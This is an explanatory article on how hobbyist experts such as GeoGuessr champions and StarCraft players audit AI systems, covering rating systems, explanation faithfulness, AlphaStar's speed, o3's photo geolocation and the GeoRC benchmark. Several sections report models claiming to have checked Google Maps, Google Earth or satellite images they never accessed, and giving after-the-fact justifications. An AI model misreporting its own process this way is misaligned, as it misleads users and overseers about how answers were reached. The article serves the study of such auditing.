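# Hobbyist expert communities as auditors of AI reasoning

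## Who hobbyist experts are and what they can check

Hobbyist experts are people with high, measurable skill in a pursuit they follow mainly for its own sake. They include champions of the geography game GeoGuessr, strong amateur chess players, and volunteers who vet bird records. Only a few earn money from the hobby. Some have begun to check the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their own subjects, and have found wrong answers and sometimes right answers with false explanations.

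An audit is a systematic check of an AI system's answers or explanations by someone outside the system. An explanation is the set of reasons a system states for its answer, whether before or after giving it. The value of a hobbyist's audit depends on the hobbyist's skill and on whether others can establish the right answer independently. Both vary a good deal between hobbies.

### The communities and how they measure skill

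GeoGuessr shows players a spot in Google Street View, asks them to mark it on a map, and awards more points for closer guesses. According to GeoGuessr's guide, ranked players climb through divisions and have an overall rating, which changes after each game by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. The Champion division is the top 0.01% of players, according to *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a study in which GeoGuessr champions assess the explanations of vision-language models (AI models that take images and text and answer in text). Players in higher divisions also get separate ratings for games in which they can move along the road and games in which they see only a still image. Anyone recruiting auditors for an AI system that works from single photographs would want the still-image rating.

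Chess has the oldest and best-documented ratings of the group. The international federation, FIDE (2023), publishes a new list every month, and newcomers enter it once they have played five games against rated opponents. Go, a board game in which two players try to surround territory, traditionally ranks learners in kyu, which count down as they improve, and strong players in dan, which count up. European tournaments add a points rating. According to the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System*, one rank equals 100 points, so an average 6 kyu is rated 1500 and an average 5 kyu 1600.

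Competitive programmers write short programs to solve set problems within a time limit. MikeMirzayanov, who founded the contest site Codeforces and posts under that name, explained in an early blog post how the site rates them. The site uses the ratings of everyone in a contest to calculate the place each person should expect to take, then raises or lowers each person's rating according to the place they actually took. The expected place depends on the other contestants, so someone rated 3000 should expect to come first among rivals rated 1000 but somewhere near the middle among rivals rated 2999. Codeforces made its formulas public in October 2015. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) describes the basic idea as a generalisation of the chess rating to contests with many participants.

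Quizbowl is a trivia contest in which players may interrupt the question to answer. Each question opens with clues that demand deep knowledge and ends with clues that most people know, so how early a player can answer is a measure of skill. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2019) considers this the format's main strength, because every added word separates players a little further. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes an event where intermediate and expert players answered standard championship questions with an average of 28.3% of the text still unread and got 84.2% of them right.

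Birdwatchers and naturalists don't play matches, so they have no match ratings. Many birders submit lists of the species they saw to eBird, an online database. In *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015) estimated observers' skill from those lists. They modelled how the number of species on a list grows with time spent looking, allowing for season, habitat, distance walked and other factors. They then calculated how many species each observer would report from the same imaginary outing, a one-hour walk of one kilometre starting at 7 am on 1 September. Observers who miss few species score higher, but the index does not directly penalise reports of birds that were not there. Kelling and colleagues leave most of those errors to eBird's reviewers. On iNaturalist, where people post photographs or sounds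 of any wild organism for others to name, the nearest thing to a rating is a record of how often a person has improved the identification of an observation and the community has later agreed.

### The Elo formula

The ratings in chess descend from the work of Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, and Codeforces adapted the same idea. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, from which anyone can calculate the expected score between two players:

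expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the two ratings are equal, d is 0 and each player's expected score is 0.5.

If a player is rated 400 points below the opponent, d is 400, the power of ten is 10, and the player's expected score is 1/11, or about 0.09 points a game. Over a hundred games, that might mean nine wins and no draws or eighteen draws and no wins, which the formula does not distinguish. The stronger player's expected score is the remaining 0.91. The derivation in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* starts from this ten-to-one ratio.

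FIDE's official table gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.08 at this gap. Elo based the table on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, whereas the formula uses the logistic curve, which has slightly fatter tails. After each game, FIDE subtracts the table's expected score from the actual score and multiplies the difference by a constant, which is 20 for most established players below 2400. A player rated 400 points below the opponent therefore gains 18.4 points for a win and drops 1.6 for a loss. Eight wins in a hundred such games would leave the rating about where it began, which is how ratings settle at a player's true level.

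A rating is relative to a pool of players, so someone choosing auditors can't compare a 2000 on Codeforces with a 2000 in chess. Ratings also measure how well a person plays, and a strong player may be only fair at judging someone else's explanation.

### Three things an auditor may judge

An auditor can ask whether an AI's answer is right, whether its stated reasons are true and relevant, and whether those reasons produced the answer. These questions are easy to confuse, so here is an invented case.

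Someone shows a vision-language model a photograph of a country road and asks where it was taken. The model answers "Slovenia" and explains that the roadside bollards have black caps, a style typical of Austria and the former Yugoslav countries, and that a sign at the junction is in Slovene.

The photo was taken in Slovenia, so the model's answer is right. The bollards it cited are in the picture and narrow the search to a handful of countries, so that reason is true and relevant. But the sign it cited at the junction does not exist, and an auditor who checked only the answer would have missed that error. If the model had added that the road is tarmac, that would have been true but almost worthless, since tarmac rules out very little.

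Now suppose the model had been trained on pictures of this road, recognised the line of hills, and would have answered "Slovenia" even with every bollard painted out. Its remark about the bollards would still be true and relevant, but the bollards would have played no part in its answer. The remark would be an after-the-fact justification, meaning a reason given to support an answer already reached by other means. A faithful explanation names what led the system to its answer, which here would be the hills.

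An explanation can also be false but faithful. The model might mistake a fence post for a black-capped bollard and base its answer on that mistake. If it cites the bollard, its explanation is false because there is no bollard, but faithful because the imagined bollard did lead to the answer. So marking an explanation true or false does not establish whether it is faithful.

For comparison, Talreja and colleagues had a language model write explanations that were purely after-the-fact justification. They told it the city and country where a photograph was taken and asked for the geographic evidence. They didn't show it the photograph, so any detail it got right could not have come from the image.

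An outsider can usually judge a model's answer and reasons because everything needed lies outside the model. The auditor can check the answer against a map and the reasons against the photograph. Talreja and colleagues point out that even a non-expert can confirm that a lane marking or a piece of writing is there. Knowing whether that marking is unique to one country or common to thirty takes expertise, which a GeoGuessr champion has. It helps if the system presents its explanation as a reasoning chain, a list of steps that each cite evidence, because the auditor can then check each step separately.

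Faithfulness concerns what happened inside the model. Two models could write the same sentence about bollards when only one of them used the bollards to reach its answer, and an auditor who has only the sentence cannot tell which one did. Auditors can partly get around this by altering the photograph and asking again. If the answer changes once the bollards are removed, they probably mattered. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the bollards, or they may have been one of several good clues. Such tests take many controlled runs, and checking more directly requires access to the model's internal computations, which hobbyists seldom have.

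People can also give reasons that differ from the ones that led them to an answer. A player who recognises a landscape at a glance may cite the bollards when someone asks why. An expert's written explanation is therefore good evidence about the photograph but weaker evidence about how the expert reached the answer.

### Where the right answers come from

Ground truth is the right answer, fixed independently of the person or system being judged. The hobbies differ most in how independent their ground truth is.

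| Source of ground truth | What fixes the answer | Independence from the auditors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map coordinates | The recorded position of the camera | Complete; no player has a say | Settles the place, but none of the reasons |
| Engine evaluation | A chess or Go engine, a specialised program far stronger than any human under normal play | High, though strong players learn from the same engines | An estimate in most positions, not a proof |
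| Hidden test cases | The program's output on inputs the contestant cannot see | High for the contestant; lower for the community, whose members often write the tests | A faulty program passes if no test touches the fault |
| Community agreement on a species | The judgment of other identifiers | Low; auditors and voters are the same people | A shared mistake counts as the truth |

Quiz answers resemble the hidden tests in that the question writer knows the answer in advance, and editors revise the question in several phases to remove ambiguity. However, the writers and editors come largely from the same circle as the players.

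Community agreement needs the most care. Under the rules in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, an observation normally reaches "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of its identifiers agree on a species. Two people who agree are enough, but if a third disagrees, the share falls to exactly two thirds and the observation loses the grade until more identifications raise the share again. According to iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?*, the method slightly favours dissent on purpose because dissenters have often turned out to be right.

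iNaturalist (2024) had more than 2,750 validators check 10,000 randomly drawn observations, and they found the agreed name correct for 95% of the Research Grade ones. Accuracy was lower for some groups, such as common European fungi, at 81% (margin of error 68% to 91%). A more serious problem is that iNaturalist chose the validators by their reputation on iNaturalist. Some participants worried that a validator might just endorse the name already on the record, and the organisers acknowledged that they would like better ways to vet people. Participants also said they often click the site's automatic suggestion to save typing. An onlooker cannot tell such a click from an independent judgment, so a plausible but wrong AI suggestion can enter the record that someone later uses to grade the AI. The 95% is reasonable evidence that experienced users agree with one another, but much weaker evidence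 that they are right, particularly for groups that few people know well.

eBird relies on appointed reviewers instead of a vote. Volunteers with local knowledge set the highest count they would expect of each species in their area at each time of year. In Lubbock County, Texas, for instance, a report of more than ten Chihuahuan ravens triggers a flag. A flagged record stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer has weighed the notes, photographs or recordings against the rarity of the claim. Some regions have only one or two reviewers, so the official answer there may be one person's opinion, usually a very well-informed one.

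When the auditors also supply the ground truth, an AI system that disagrees with them is automatically counted as wrong, and the audit cannot show when the system was right. This problem doesn't arise when the ground truth is a map coordinate, because the location doesn't depend on the auditors' judgment.

### Why researchers on oversight take an interest

Scalable oversight refers to methods for people to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at a task. Supervisors who can't do the job as well as the worker can't simply redo the work and compare, so they need another way to tell good work from bad. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, and uses the Elo formula to model the contest between them.

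Researchers can use hobbies to test such methods on people. Because skill is graded, a researcher can choose an overseer who is weaker than the adviser by a known amount, say 400 points, and then vary the gap. Because the answers can be checked, the researcher can hide them, ask the overseer to judge the adviser's claims, and then count how many judgments were right. Fields such as policy advice and long-range planning have no answer key to score those judgments against.

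The third attraction is that hobbyists do a large amount of expert work for free, which would be very expensive to pay for. eBird passed two billion bird observations in June 2025 (Birding Wire, 2026), nearly all from people who were out birding anyway. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) notes that people answer trivia questions as a hobby, though they may not answer search-engine queries for fun, and that quizbowl has records of many players at different levels answering the same kinds of question.

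Unpaid experts choose when they help and what they work on, though. eBird reminds impatient users that its reviewers have jobs and sometimes go birding themselves. In the iNaturalist test, one volunteer who normally identifies species only around New England received observations from elsewhere. The volunteer objected that identifying them would defeat part of the experiment's purpose, and decided not to identify anything for it until hearing from the organisers.

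## Case reports from StarCraft and GeoGuessr players

A case report is a detailed account of how an AI system behaved on one or a few occasions. It is the easiest kind of audit for a hobbyist to produce, since it takes little more than a claim worth doubting and some free time. StarCraft II players produced many in 2019, after a program beat two professional players. GeoGuessr players and bloggers did the same in 2025, when a chatbot proved surprisingly good at identifying where photographs were taken.

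### AlphaStar's speed

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and fight each other's armies in real time. A player who controls units quickly and precisely can beat a larger army. In December 2018 AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won five matches in a row against the professional TLO, who was not playing his usual faction. A week later it won five more against MaNa, a higher-ranked professional who specialised in that faction. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, released recordings of the matches, and said that AlphaStar had played at speeds similar to a human's.

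Players usually measure speed in actions per minute. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that the raw numbers support DeepMind. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa's burst rate, the highest average over any five seconds, was also higher, at 615 against AlphaStar's 495.

Many players thought these figures didn't measure what mattered. A StarCraft replay lists every command each side gave, so anyone can look up what a burst consisted of. MaNa's fastest burst came early in the game, when he switched back and forth between selecting his workers and his main building without giving either an order. Players call such clicks spam, and they call the remaining actions effective actions. AlphaStar's fastest burst came in the battle that probably won it the game. It gave commands at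 a rate of about 41 in five seconds, most of them related to the fighting. It moved its units out of danger, concentrated fire on the most vulnerable enemies and used a special ability to lift others off the ground.

The fair comparison is between bursts in combat. Korzekwa examined 15 tournament replays involving players known for speed. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions a minute outside combat, sometimes by holding down a key to repeat one order. In combat they usually peaked between 200 and 350, and after excluding spam and base-building, Korzekwa could not confidently credit anyone with more than 400 to 450. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged over 400 for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and it peaked at nearly 500 or higher in every game it won. It also never misclicked, because it sent commands directly to the game instead of using a mouse.

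Korzekwa, who is not a StarCraft expert, sorted combat from non-combat by eye and found the two hard to separate. A few misjudged bursts would change these numbers, but probably not enough to eliminate the gap. The players were right that AlphaStar had a large speed advantage when it mattered, and that the averages hid it.

Some critics made claims that the replays couldn't confirm. Aleksi Pietikäinen's essay on the matches tried to explain AlphaStar's speed. AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, and Pietikäinen suggested that it had picked up the human habit of spam clicking, which used up its allowance of actions, so DeepMind had to raise the allowance. The essay admitted that this was partly speculation. Replays show a player's commands but not why DeepMind chose a particular limit. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about fairness, because spam clicks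 don't help win battles. If AlphaStar was still spamming, its raw speed exaggerated its advantage. Both the theory and the complaint can be right only if AlphaStar later turned the spare clicks into useful ones and DeepMind left the limit unchanged. That may have happened, but nobody outside DeepMind could tell from the replays.

They also couldn't tell whether AlphaStar would have won at human speed. Korzekwa thought it had probably won through speed, but that the question was harder than many critics allowed. The live match that accompanied the January announcement didn't settle it. In the earlier matches AlphaStar had seen the whole map at once, apart from areas the game hides from both sides, whereas a human has to move a camera around. For the live match DeepMind made AlphaStar use a camera too, and MaNa won. But this version had only half the training of the ones that had beaten him,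 and MaNa had also found a tactic it couldn't handle, so one game can't show whether the camera, the shorter training or the tactic explains his win.

DeepMind responded to the complaints with a new version of AlphaStar, which it entered anonymously in the ordinary European rankings in July 2019, against players who had agreed to possibly face it. This version had to use a camera view, and DeepMind said it had consulted professionals about tighter speed limits. In the replays Korzekwa looked at, the suspected AlphaStar accounts peaked at about 380 actions a minute, outside combat.

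Players soon began to identify those accounts. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, was streaming a match when his opponent began to behave oddly, such as by flying workers into his base to attack units. After winning, Lowko watched the replay and saw that the opponent had never used control groups, the shortcut keys that select a set of units at once. Korzekwa knew of no high-level player who does without them. Other players posted dozens of replays in which the opponent didn't use them either. The suspected player also walled itself into its own base and kept using failing tactics, though the accounts won 90 to 95% of their early matches and reached the top 200 in the region. Nobody knows how many AlphaStar games went unnoticed, because people posted only the ones that had made them suspicious.

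### OpenAI's o3 and the location of photographs

The StarCraft players had a complete record of what AlphaStar did. Six years later, when people began testing a model's ability to locate photos, they had little besides its answers and its own account of how it reached them.

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a picture of a beach to o3, a new OpenAI model, which correctly identified it as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its explanation cited tan sand, medium surf and a grey winter sky, which would fit many beaches. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, commenters suspected that o3 had got the answer some other way. It might have used a memory of where Piper lived, her internet address, or the photograph's metadata, which often includes GPS coordinates. If so, its explanation was an after-the-fact justification.

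Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked Master I, tested the metadata theory. Willison (2025) notes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that Patterson's rating was just short of the top division. In a five-round match, o3 got every country right. Patterson was closer in three rounds, but o3 was so close in the other two that it narrowly won on points.

Patterson also planted false GPS coordinates in the image files, and o3 still found the real places. When reminded to read the coordinates in one file, o3 replied that they pointed to suburban Bangkok, but the picture showed Andean coffee country. This shows that o3 can locate photos without relying on coordinates. It might still rely on coordinates that fit the scene, so removing the metadata altogether is the safer precaution.

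Readers raised a better objection to the match, which was that the two sides had not played by the same rules. Patterson had left web access on, and o3 ran searches in two of the five rounds, although GeoGuessr's rules forbid such outside help. In the Austrian round, o3 read a taxi firm's web address off a car window and found the town by looking up the firm. The objection was sound, so Patterson reran both rounds without search and added the results to the post. The guesses were nearly identical, which strengthened Patterson's evidence.

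Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's assessment of o3's stated reasons. Most of what o3 wrote about signs and road lines was accurate or nearly so, though it cropped the pictures repeatedly and advertising distracted it several times. Patterson concluded that o3 seemed to reach its guesses from those details. The evidence was mainly that both the reasons and the guesses were good, which is not enough to show that the explanations were faithful.

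The suspicion about memory had some basis. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) describes having to switch off ChatGPT's memory features because the model would otherwise draw on earlier conversations.

### Alexander's photographs and his readers' repeats

Alexander took more precautions. He used one Street View image, and the rest were his own old photographs, which had never been online. He took screenshots of them, re-saved these to remove metadata, and flipped them left to right to make them harder to match with stored images. He also used a very long prompt that Piper had written for the task.

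| Picture | True location | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region; about 110 miles out when he asked for a precise spot |
| Rocks and a home-made flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| Student bedroom | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered as a typical example |
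| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Brown river water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges; the Mekong came fourth |
| The house behind the lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Alexander was convinced that the ability was real, but o3's reasons often didn't satisfy him. For the plain, o3 seemed to settle on the right region too quickly for the evidence it cited. When he told o3 that its guess for the house was wrong, it replied that in hindsight it should have known. An explanation the model writes after being told the answer can't be evidence of how it would have found that answer itself.

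Piper also warns o3 in the prompt that it tends to imagine it has checked satellite images when it has not looked at any. A user can catch this kind of false explanation without knowing any geography, provided there is a record of which tools the model used. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), a test of newer systems by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, found that models similarly claimed to have used map tools that they may not have had full access to. ChatGPT later said that it had not really matched the terrain in Google Earth, but a log of its tool use would be better evidence than its own account.

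Readers who repeated Alexander's experiment had mixed results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One tried unpublished street scenes from Siberia, and o3 sometimes got the country wrong when there was no flag or Russian writing. Another gave it a mountain landscape in Kyrgyzstan, and it guessed Colorado. The most thorough, who posted as Disordered Fermion, used the same prompt on ten photographs with the metadata removed. o3's guesses were within about 3 km for four of them, between 230 and 760 km off for three, and at least 3,800 km off for the other three, including a scene in central Illinois that it placed in Japan.

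Disordered Fermion noticed that o3's successes were mostly tourist destinations. Alexander thought this was the most useful rule of thumb anyone had offered, since Piper's beach and his own Nepalese trail were tourist spots and his old house was not. When he tried two more mountains, o3 recognised Mount Fuji but placed a close-up from Mount Olympus in the American Midwest. Given the full photograph, it listed Olympus only as its third guess. The tourist hypothesis is reasonable and has a little support, but a proper test would need many photographs, sorted in advance by how often people photograph each place.

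Readers who knew GeoGuessr thought Alexander was too easily impressed by o3. They pointed to Trevor Rainbolt, a player on YouTube who makes comparable guesses within seconds. Experts are useful here for more than spotting errors, because they know how much a very good human can infer from a patch of grass. But their objection didn't show how o3 compared with strong players on unfamiliar photographs, and the clips of Rainbolt were picked for effect as well.

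### Larger tests by journalists and developers

Bellingcat, an investigative group that often has to establish where a picture was taken, began more systematic tests in June 2025. It gave a range of models 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and o4-mini-high, a close relative of o3, did best. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints Bellingcat's report on a second round that August. This time Google's AI Mode did best, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photograph showed a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models had answered Scheveningen because of the wheel, since that Dutch resort has one on its pier. The strongest versions of GPT-5 placed the photograph on a beach in France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk.

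By then OpenAI had removed o4-mini-high from the model menu, so outsiders could no longer check Bellingcat's result for it. Auditors can suddenly lose access to a model if they don't have a lasting copy of it.

The latest round used 52 unpublished and generally harder photographs. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, report that the best models placed more than half of them within 25 km. Several models placed at least ten within 1 km, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time. Postma and Ramalho scored the models with GeoGuessr's own points and with a logarithmic score, on which cutting the error to a tenth earns the same credit at any distance. They added the logarithmic score because GeoGuessr's points hardly distinguish an error of 500 metres from one of 5 km, a difference that can matter a great deal to an investigator.

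Bellingcat was responding to a claim by the AI company Anthropic that models were approaching superhuman ability at locating photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that its model Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km on 6,000 photographs, without search or other tools. The median for GeoGuessr's Champion division is 151 km. However, the champions used Street View, where they could turn and move around, while the model was given single photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Anthropic acknowledges that it had no human results for these photographs. The size of the gap makes the claim plausible, but a direct comparison would need both to work from the same photographs.

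The Chinese fact-checkers used the same 151 km benchmark to test six tools on ten photographs from ten countries, giving each tool a single attempt. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km but missed three of the ten by more than 25 km, and two tools with larger median errors scored more total points because they were more consistent. The photograph the checkers had rated easiest was a street scene beside the Los Angeles Hall of Justice, with a bus-stop sign and a landmark building, but Gemini placed it in Japan. Human experts may therefore misjudge where a model will fail, although 澎湃新闻 rightly warns against drawing strong conclusions from ten photographs.

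### From single cases to rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a flaw exists. A single Los Angeles photograph is enough to show that Gemini can place an easily identified American street in Japan. A few cases can also settle a dispute that is only about those cases. DeepMind's claim about speed concerned a small set of matches, and the critics had the replays of all of them.

Claims about o3 were about photographs in general, and a handful of cases is little evidence for or against them. If Disordered Fermion's ten photographs had been a random sample of everything people might show the model, four close answers would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The photographs were one person's own pictures, not a random sample.

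Selective posting makes the problem worse. If a hundred people each try one photograph, the model gets thirty right, and only those thirty people post about it, everyone else sees thirty successes and no failures. People also like to share ridiculous mistakes, which can bias the sample the other way. They are least likely to share ordinary results, such as a guess 250 km off with a dull but fair explanation. To learn how often o3's explanations were false, someone had to choose the photographs first and grade every explanation, as GeoGuessr champions later did for other models.

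Piper's long prompt did not improve o3's accuracy in a systematic test, although anecdotes had suggested that it helped. Piper had built the prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error. Many people tried it, got impressive answers and gave it some of the credit. Alexander even discounted Patterson's match partly because Patterson hadn't used it. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke eventually ran o3 on 200 images, both with the prompt and with a simple request. The median error was 102 km with Piper's prompt and 83 km without it. Some of the images may have been in o3's training data, but that would not explain why the prompt failed to help. The test took about six hours and cost $15. Goedecke points out that it would have been more expensive and laborious in 2025, and that the story had lasted only about a week.

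## GeoGuessr champions mark the explanations of vision-language models

Talreja and colleagues at Georgia Tech went beyond single cases and built GeoRC, a benchmark (a standard test that anyone can run on a new model) that compares models' reasons with those of three GeoGuessr players. Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam play in the Champion division. All three study at Georgia Tech and are co-authors of the paper, so they helped design the test and supplied its answers.

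### How the players wrote their reasons

The 500 scenes come from 100 GeoGuessr games of five rounds each, on popular maps that sample Street View around the world. Each player wrote a reasoning chain for the same 150 scenes, and the three players divided the other 350 among themselves, for a total of 800 chains. According to a Georgia Tech news article (2026), each player analyzed 500 images, but that would have produced 1,500 chains.

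The instructions asked players to follow their actual thought process, in any order. For each feature they cited, they had to describe what it looked like and where in the world it occurs, so that a reader could check it. A bare label such as "this is an Austria bollard" was not enough. Players also had to admit when a clue was weak, and end by stating how far they could narrow down the location.

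In one reasoning chain, the player starts with the double yellow centre lines, which many countries in the Americas use. The player then notes North American-style wooden electricity poles beside round concrete ones, which are more common in Europe, and this mixture suggests Argentina. A chalet-like house points to one of the country's alpine tourist areas, and a ridge and dry scrub fit the Sierras de Córdoba. The player concludes that the place is certainly Argentina and suggests Provincial Route 1 in San Luis, based on the angles of the ridge and the road.

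Talreja and colleagues had a language model sort the players' points by subject. Infrastructure was the most common with 941 mentions, followed by vegetation with 797, and culture was the least common with 84. Another 308 concerned Street View itself, which helps players in the game but doesn't help anyone locate an ordinary photograph. For example, Casapu placed one scene in a US territory partly because the bed of a truck was visible, and Google had used a truck to film several of those islands.

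The models all received the same prompt, with instructions to act as a professional GeoGuessr player, guess the country and city, and list the evidence that led to the guess, one point per line. The prompt also suggested what to look for, including lane markings, soil and bollards.

### Scoring a reasoning chain

GeoRC scores a model's chain by how much it overlaps with an expert's chain for the same scene. A judge compares each of the model's points with the whole expert chain and gives it up to 100, depending on how well the expert's points support it. The average is the precision. The judge then works in the other direction, comparing each of the expert's points with the model's chain, and the average of those scores is the recall. Precision is low when a model cites things the expert didn't, and recall is low when it misses things the expert did. The F1 score combines them:

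F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model gives three reasons, which score 80, 40 and 0. Its precision is 120/3, or 40. The expert gave two reasons, which score 80 and 20 against the model's chain, so the recall is 50. F1 is 2 × 40 × 50 / 90, or about 44. F1 stays closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a model gains little by listing every detail it can see.

The players marked some chains themselves, though never their own. They had to judge the features in the image and ignore the geography. Two chains count as agreeing if both mention white outer road lines, even if one links them to Africa and the other to the Middle East. A model can therefore describe a pole correctly, assign it to the wrong continent and still get full marks for that point. But a true and useful observation can score nothing if the expert left it out.

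Marking every model's chains by hand would have taken thousands of comparisons, so Talreja and colleagues tested three automated judges on 225 pairs of chains that the players had marked.

| Judge | Method | Correlation with players' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Point by point | A small language model, Qwen3-4B, makes the comparison described above | 0.69 |
| Key phrases | A language model reduces each point to key phrases, and a program measures how close their meanings are | 0.68 |
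| With the photograph | A vision-language model also checks the points against the image | 0.50 |

The judge with access to the photograph did worst, although the researchers had hoped it would catch invented details. On the models' reasoning chains, it was off by 24 points on average. The researchers chose the point-by-point judge, though its lead over the key-phrase method is tiny and disappears on two other measures of correlation.

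With a correlation of 0.69, the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in the players' marks. The judge was typically off by about 12 points, so its score for any single chain is unreliable. Across 800 comparisons, most of the random error should cancel out, and on the marked sample the judge's scores were about as high overall as the players' marks.

The judge can be oddly lenient, however. In the Georgia Tech lecture *Geolocation*, co-author James Hays goes through an example in which the judge compared Gemini 3's reasoning chain for a Malaysian road with Diao's and gave it a precision of 78.5. All seven of Gemini's points scored at least 60, including one about a concrete drainage ditch, even though Diao had not mentioned any ditch.

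### The scores

| Source of the chain | Precision | Recall | F1 | Countries right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90–97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.2 | 44.3 | 42.8 | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
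| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 35.6 | 25.2 | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 22.3 | 36.9 | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Invented from the place name, without the photo | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| An expert's chain for a different place | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |
| An expert's chain in other words | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.9 | – |

The F1 column averages the scores of individual pairs, so it doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.

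The judge passes both checks in the last two rows. It gives a high score to the same reasons in different words and almost no credit to a reasoning chain about a different place. The experts' agreement with one another scores only 57 because each of them stops once the evidence is sufficient, and they don't all pick the same evidence. The sensible target for a model is therefore 57, not 100.

GPT-4.1 has the highest model score, 13 points below the experts. Its lead over the next three models is within the margin of error. In the first version of the paper, Talreja and colleagues reported scores of 42.3 for GPT-4.1 and 53.9 for the experts. The revision changed the scores by a few points but left a similar gap.

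The four small models at the bottom are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They score only a little above the chains that a language model invented from the name of the place, and those invented chains have higher precision than any of the four models. Someone who knows that a photograph was taken in the rural Philippines can write "coconut palms and concrete poles" without looking at it, and will often be right. Some of every model's score may come from that kind of stereotype.

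### Finding the place and explaining it

GPT-4.1 has the top explanation score but gets only 78% of countries right. Gemini 3 Pro gets 90% right but scores 40 for its explanations. A larger share of what Gemini wrote matched the experts' points, but it left out more of what the experts had noticed. The mismatch also arises partly because the explanation score covers features and not geography, so a model can mention the right poles and name the wrong country without losing marks for its explanation.

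Accuracy and explanation are still related overall, since the small models are worse at both. The relationship disappears only among the five large models, whose explanation scores differ little.

The accuracy figures for players and models come from different sets of scenes. The three players' percentages correspond to 145, 135 and 146 correct answers on the 150 scenes they shared, while most of the large models' percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers only over the full 500. The players also sometimes used GeoGuessr's compass, which the models didn't have. Santanam's 90% is slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91%. Talreja and colleagues suggest that humans are still better at finding the place, but the test conditions differed too much for these numbers to settle it. Casapu told Georgia Tech that perhaps only a handful of players can still beat some of the top models.

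The same mismatch affects the explanation scores, but it matters less. The experts' score of 57 comes from 450 comparisons on the shared scenes. Each model's score comes from 800 comparisons, one for every expert chain, and 450 of those are also on the shared scenes. If the choice of scenes explained the whole gap, GPT-4.1 would have to average 57 on the shared scenes and only 27 on the rest. That would be strange unless the shared scenes were far easier to explain, so most of the gap is probably real.

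### The mistakes in the models' reasons

Talreja and colleagues also read low-scoring chains to see what had gone wrong. One common fault was geographic misattribution, where a model wrongly treats a feature as proof of a particular country. Shown a road in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a white roadside post with an orange reflector the standard German design and answered Germany. Diao noticed that the post had a black stripe with two orange stripes inside it, which narrowed the location to Czechia or Slovakia, and then used the road lines to choose Czechia.

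Models also hallucinate, citing details that are absent from the photograph or misidentified. In a photograph taken in India, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified distant industrial buildings as a particular sugar company's plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt, and called the roofs, smokestacks and tower a perfect match.

A hallucination can accompany a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but its explanation described reading the first letters of "Zolotonosha", a Ukrainian city, in blurry writing on a bus stop, then confirming the exact street on Google Maps. The model had no access to Google Maps or any other tool. Qwen3-VL, which placed an Australian scene in New Zealand, similarly described examining Google Earth. It also named a North Island town and put it in Canterbury, which is on the South Island.

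Other reasons are true but don't help locate the image. Llama 3.2's explanation for the same Australian scene included a blue sky with white clouds, described as consistent with the climate of Victoria. Talreja and colleagues call this axiomatic irrelevance, and it lowers precision because experts don't bother to write such things down.

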